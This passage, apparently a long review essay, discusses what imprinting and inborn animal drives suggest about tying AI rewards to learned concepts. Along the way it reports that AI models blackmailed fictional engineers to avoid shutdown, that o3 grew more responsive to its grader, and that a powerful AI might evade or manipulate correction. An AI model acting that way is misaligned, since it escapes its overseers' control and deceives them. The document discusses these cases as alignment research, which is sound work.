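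Another commenter suggested raising an AI like a child, with carefully chosen early experiences. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters, but doubted that a good upbringing could make up for a bad reward function. He thinks animals usually keep learning and only occasionally get stuck with what they learned early. For example, a mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a smell soon stops responding to the smell if the cheese stops coming. He expects AI to keep learning in the real world too, where its designers can no longer choose its experiences. On this view, an early attachment lasts only if something special preserves it, as may happen in imprinting.

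### The visceral reaction updating dilemma

In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes gives a shorter version of the problem, which he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some system labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and these labels train an AI's immediate reactions.

- If the AI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually meet situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant.
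- If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will change until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

A related "value drift dilemma" is whether to lock in particular values, for instance that torture is bad. Locking them in rules out moral growth and may produce an AI that fails when the world changes, but otherwise designers cannot predict what the AI will want after great changes in technology and understanding.

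Byrnes writes that he kept rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma and the next plan because of the other side. He now thinks that both dilemmas are unavoidable and that humanity would face them even if nobody could build such an AI. He tentatively favors mostly letting the AI keep updating its values rather than locking them in, because people already live that way.

Byrnes hopes two things would make this safer. First, the AI could start by thinking through the dangers of future technology and discussing them with people. This would delay some of the changes that make the labels unreliable, although hard thinking alone might disrupt the AI's concepts. Second, he would trust the AI to use foresight to preserve the values that mattered to it.

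This is more a choice between risks than a solution to the dilemma. Foresight helps only if the AI already has good values when it starts to protect them, and Byrnes doubts that training produces good values before bad ones. Continued updating needs a reliable source of correction. In an imagined debate in the same essay, a pessimist points out that people tend to go wrong when they have no social contact or when nobody can check their power. An AI much more powerful than the people around it might be able to evade or manipulate most attempts to correct it. The optimist hopes that designers could make the AI less dependent on such checks than people are, but Byrnes leaves the question open.

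One commenter proposed that the AI should predict where a series of changes to its values would lead. It could then refuse a change that would eventually make it accept torture, but it should not refuse one just to keep an arbitrary concept it started with. The commenter thought this would require reasonably good starting values and some motivation to defer to human feedback.

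## Arguments over whether the animal case carries over to AI

Byrnes studies human drives because, as he writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, then AIs that are sufficiently like people can too. Cannell and another AI researcher, Beren Millidge, make a similar argument from evolution. Brains have to tie inborn drives to concepts that they learn later, and nearly all of them manage it, so the problem has a solution, and engineers have better tools for finding one than evolution had.

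### The existence proof

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, the essay that introduced proxy matching, Cannell argues that any intelligent animal needs a general drive to gain knowledge, resources and influence, because these help with almost anything it might do later. But an animal with no other drive would keep accumulating food and power and would rarely spend any of it on offspring. Evolution balanced this drive with others, such as lust and love, which had to refer to particular things in the animal's learned model of the world. Cannell concludes that if evolution could solve the problem approximately, people can do better.

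Millidge's example is human sexuality. Almost everyone comes to want sex, usually with someone they could have children with. The drive arrives at puberty, after the brain has spent a decade learning from experiences that evolution could not control. People want sex before they have had it, so they cannot have learned to want it by finding it rewarding.

Millidge also thinks the signal behind this must contain little information, because hormones cause many of the changes at puberty and spread too widely through the brain to set individual connections. The genes seem to supply only the desire, since people still have to learn how to find a partner. He puts evolution's success rate above 95% and says he would be happy with such odds for AI.

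The cross-fostering experiments support part of Millidge's argument. Testosterone brought out the usual mating preference in castrated male sheep and goats, so a hormone can switch on a drive whose object the animal has already learned. But the experiments also count against Millidge's view that the drive is mostly independent of earlier experience, because upbringing largely determined which species zebra finches courted. Finches can learn the object instead of having it genetically specified because they nearly always grow up with their own species.

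One commenter suggested that people get much of their idea of sex from fiction. Millidge agreed that culture shapes the learned concept, and he thinks the fear of death works in a similar way, with a few inborn fears becoming attached to a concept of death that each person learns. This would explain why people disagree about an imaginary teleporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Nobody has an inborn reaction to teleporters, so whether a person fears one depends on whether their concept of death covers it.

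### Finding a mate and passing on genes

Another commenter objected that sexual desire is an imperfect stand-in for passing on genes, the only thing natural selection favours. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having children. Millidge had already noted this, but he was impressed that people still want sex in surroundings so unlike those of their ancestors.

Millidge and the commenter disagree partly about what to measure. Millidge asks whether a drive became tied to its target concept, while the commenter asks whether the target was the right one. An engineer needs the answer to both questions to be yes. If she gives a robot duckling a drive to stay near its mother so that it stays safe, the drive helps only while the mother is somewhere safe.

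Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a success even in evolutionary terms. He puts that success at more than 10,000 times that expected of a typical great ape species. If high intelligence usually broke the link between drives and reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to find traces of earlier intelligent species that had stopped reproducing and died out. As far as he knows, they have found none.

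His critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, and that people knowingly have fewer children than they could. One critic described a gene that spreads while it harms the whole species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene's spread gradually makes life harder for everyone, until all animals leave 30% fewer than they otherwise would. Carriers do better at every stage, so eventually every animal has the gene. Each then leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 times as many offspring as its ancestors did, and the species may die out.

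Cannell replied that such a gene could fail in the long run by being too successful, and that selection also acts on species, which favours defences against genes of this kind. The critic answered that most selection happens within species, and that anyone who picks an extreme outcome and then calls it the goal will never find a failure.

The critic explains natural selection better than Cannell does, but Cannell's main point does not depend on who is right about that. People who fear AI expect a total loss, and human intelligence has not been a total loss for human genes. Still, this is one case, and Cannell acknowledges that nobody would be here to discuss it if it had gone badly enough.

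Evolution can also succeed despite many individual failures. Cannell writes that its safeguards fail in many people and that this does not matter for the species. Such failures would matter to an engineer if one badly motivated AI could cause a disaster. If 20 powerful AIs each have an independent 95% chance of having the right values, the chance that all do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they are copies of one model, they will probably all have the right values or all have the wrong ones.

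### How many attempts it takes

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures in a world of food, obstacles and predators. Each creature inherited one network that rated its situation as good or bad, and another that learned to act on those ratings. In the first generations most of the ratings were wrong, so a creature could learn to get better at running towards predators. The ratings improved only through selection over many generations.

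An evolutionary psychologist has used this experiment to urge caution about AI, arguing that animals alive today descend from the rare successes after quadrillions of failures, and that AI designers cannot make that many attempts. Byrnes replied that the failures are weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including those that an engineer would find easy. He considers it an open question whether there is a shortcut to a good reward function.

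Cannell's answer is to give engineers many attempts in simulation. AI agents would grow up among other agents in worlds without advanced technology, and researchers would see whether the agents that gained power used it to help others. The agents would not know about computers, so they could not easily guess that they were in a simulation. Cannell would also try to keep out religions that promise judgement after death, because an agent that thought its life was a test would have a selfish reason to behave well.

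One reviewer found the plan promising but worried about the cost of computing. He thought a simulated village might reveal a psychopath, but that researchers would need a larger society to see how an AI treats outsiders. The agents might also be less ambitious in a small world than in the real one. By contrast, evolution tested each chick's detector in much the same surroundings where the next generation would use it. Researchers could not easily run this test on today's language models, because those models learn from text full of computers and AI.

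### Agents that can change what they respond to

Unlike a chick, a capable AI might be able to alter its own detector and build something to set it off. One commenter told Millidge that human sexuality is reliable only because people are not yet good at modifying themselves. Millidge partly agreed, but he guessed that most people would keep their sex drive even if they could rewrite their own minds.

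People already manufacture triggers for built-in detectors, and pornography is one example. The writer Scott Alexander, in an essay on what sexual fetishes might teach AI researchers, counts it as a major failure of evolution's method because it can partly substitute for sex with another person. Millidge is surprised by how little it has changed behaviour. Neither gives figures, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

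Binding might offer some protection, because if a drive comes to depend on a learned concept, fooling the original detector should no longer satisfy it. But an AI could still pursue the learned concept in ways its designers never wanted, even if it understood the concept correctly. Byrnes imagines a superintelligent AI that wants people to admire it. It might brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more admiration than any human can now.

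### Targets with no characteristic look

Turner's argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* is strongest for the values that designers most want, because human welfare, unlike a mother hen, is not a visible object. Byrnes accepts some of this. He has ideas for giving an AI a goal that is concrete, that designers can check immediately, or that concerns people's feelings, but he does not know how to give it a goal such as "what an idealized version of us would want".

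However, some human reactions seem to depend on things that have no particular look. In *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025), Byrnes discusses attraction to people of high status. Status can come from wealth, fame or power, and no inborn detector could recognise all of these. But meeting someone important feels high-stakes, which makes the heart beat faster and the pupils widen. Byrnes suggests that a sudden reaction like this, at the moment of thinking about a person, helps to trigger sexual attraction, especially in women. The inborn circuit would then have to detect only the body's reaction, and learning would determine who causes it.

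Such a signal would sometimes mislead. Byrnes quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's account of going for coffee with a man she had not found attractive. When her face flushed and her stomach fluttered, she decided that she was attracted to him after all, but she then went home, threw up and spent a week in bed with flu.

Byrnes wrote this essay quickly, without thoroughly studying earlier research, and it relies partly on stereotypes about men and women. The essay is more useful as an example of how a brain could detect an abstract target than as evidence that brains do so. He expects evolution's solutions to such problems to "only sorta work" and to have side effects.

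Alexander's essay is about side effects of this kind. He supposes that genes give the brain a rough description of a suitable partner, made up of simple features such as smooth skin, and that the brain forms a category around whatever fits. The category usually centres on other people, but latex is smoother than any skin, so for a few people it may centre on latex instead. On this account, a fetish forms when the sex drive is mistakenly tied to something that matches the description well or that happened to accompany the intended target.

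Alexander stresses that he is speculating, and two explanations of foot fetishes show how little the evidence constrains such accounts. The brain's touch map represents the feet next to the genitals, so Alexander suggests that a wiring error could make a slightly wrong inborn address lead to the feet. In Byrnes's explanation, the circuit works normally. He points out that feet are ticklish and that people defend them by reflex, so touching them causes the same bodily reaction that he thinks contributes to attraction.

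Alexander doubts that AI designers need to copy evolution's method, because they can train an AI directly and give it far more information than genes can give a brain. He is more interested in why the same rough description leads most people to one category and a few to another. In surveys, autistic people report more fetishes, which he thinks may reflect a perceptual style that focuses on detail. He asks whether AI systems have a comparable setting that affects how they generalise.

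### Indifference to people and concern for teddy bears

Byrnes describes two ways that an AI meant to care about people could go wrong in recognising them. If its detector misses real people, the AI may be as indifferent to them as most humans are to bacteria. If it responds to things that merely resemble people, the AI may devote resources to the "welfare" of teddy bears that could have gone to humans.

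According to Byrnes, people's inborn detectors for things like faces and voices reliably lead them to care about their families and not about bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ on the cases in between. For instance, some people care about the feelings of flies.

The earlier duckling calculation suggests that both errors could be systematic. A learner that simply matches its detector will include any class of things that sets the detector off more than half the time. An AI that learned from video would see many dolls and cartoon characters with faces and voices, and might include them all. It might also leave out a person who appeared only as a name in a spreadsheet, because the name would not set off a detector of faces or voices. More video of the same kind would not correct either error.

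Designers could use ordinary machine learning to build much better detectors than brains have. Byrnes leans towards tuning them to respond to people but not animals. He expects the AI would still treat animals well, because most people want that when it requires no sacrifice from them. That would make animals' welfare depend on human wishes, so choosing the detector's settings involves a moral decision.

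A better detector would not settle the boundary permanently, because motivation can move it. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because his friends do. People also sometimes shut out a person who is suffering, because thinking about the suffering is unpleasant and they feel better when they don't. Byrnes thinks people constantly make such choices without noticing, based largely on which option feels better.

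An AI with a similar drive might find it easier to stop seeing someone as a person than to help them. It could also have a reason to count more things as people. If it finds others' happiness rewarding, it gains by including things that are easy to please, such as a teddy bear.

Byrnes offers a more speculative example from ancient Mesopotamia, where people fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. He suggests that realistic images seemed alive to adults there until sometime around 1300–800 BC. If so, much the same inborn detectors produced a different boundary in that culture between what seems alive and what doesn't.

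### Whether language models need a seed detector

A chick has its detectors and its drive to follow before it has a concept of its mother. Language models instead acquire concepts such as honesty first, by learning to predict an enormous amount of human text. Developers then train them to behave in particular ways, and can refer to those concepts by their ordinary names.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), sees an important difference between evolution and AI training. Natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at passing on genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. A language model, however, understands "helpfulness" and "honesty" early in its training. Carlsmith thinks this makes its motives more likely to use those concepts, though a model can understand them without caring about them. In *Claude's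 Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company likewise expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because it learned from human text.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) describes an earlier dispute over how much such understanding helps. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written about a genie that, when asked to get someone's mother out of a building, throws her out. Critics said that language models had turned out to understand such requests well, so the institute should become more optimistic. Its researchers replied that they had always thought the hard part was getting an AI to care. In imprinting terms, text gives the model its target concept, but something still has to tie the model's behaviour to that concept.

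Written principles may be able to do this. In earlier tests, AI models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this behaviour by training Claude on examples of good advice about difficult ethical questions. This helped, and they hypothesised that the examples taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They then used documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about an AI that behaves well. These reduced the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although they were unrelated to the test scenarios.

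That is good evidence that a description in words can select a concept broad enough to affect behaviour in new situations. It is weaker evidence that the model cares about what the words describe, because a model that had only learned how a good AI acts in stories might do equally well.

Interpretability tools offer a more direct method, which Byrnes tentatively favours for giving a brain-like AI concepts of human emotion. As in his earlier plan for "human flourishing", programmers would find and label the concepts once the AI had formed them, and would then face his dilemma about whether to keep updating the labels. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find recognisable human concepts inside current models, but cautions that these are also the concepts researchers are most likely to notice.

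Sceptics can reply that all these methods are still crude signals. When a person rates an answer as honest, the rating fits "seems honest" at least as well as "is honest". A written principle refers to whatever the model takes its words to mean. An internal pattern that is active whenever people on screen are happy may represent smiling rather than happiness. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that even if a model's answers about good and bad outcomes look right, they are only a proxy for what people value. He imagined Barnett replying that the answers are already fine in practice and will improve as models do.

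Learning from text first seems to make a crude signal more useful. In the duckling example, the drive became tied to the mother only if the duckling already preferred concepts of individuals to broader ones. Text may give a language model a comparable preference for ordinary human concepts, so that a modest amount of training on honesty selects that concept. But the duckling's preference stayed the same size while evidence for the wrong concept accumulated, and long reinforcement learning might likewise outweigh a language model's preference. OpenAI's o3 had also learned from human text, yet it became more responsive to its grader as its training continued.

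Carlsmith thinks some error is tolerable. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives, and that these AIs will take over the world to satisfy them. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may be strange, and thinks this would be disastrous in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals with enormous power. But he thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize control. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, and are still reliable enough for many uses. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

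The case for a seed detector is stronger if future AI works more like a brain. Byrnes expects that language models will not lead to true general intelligence and that researchers will turn to designs that learn continuously from built-in rewards. The essay in Asterisk acknowledges that if he is wrong, his model of the brain is of little use to AI safety. If he is right, such an AI would need some way to connect its built-in rewards to concepts it had not yet learned.
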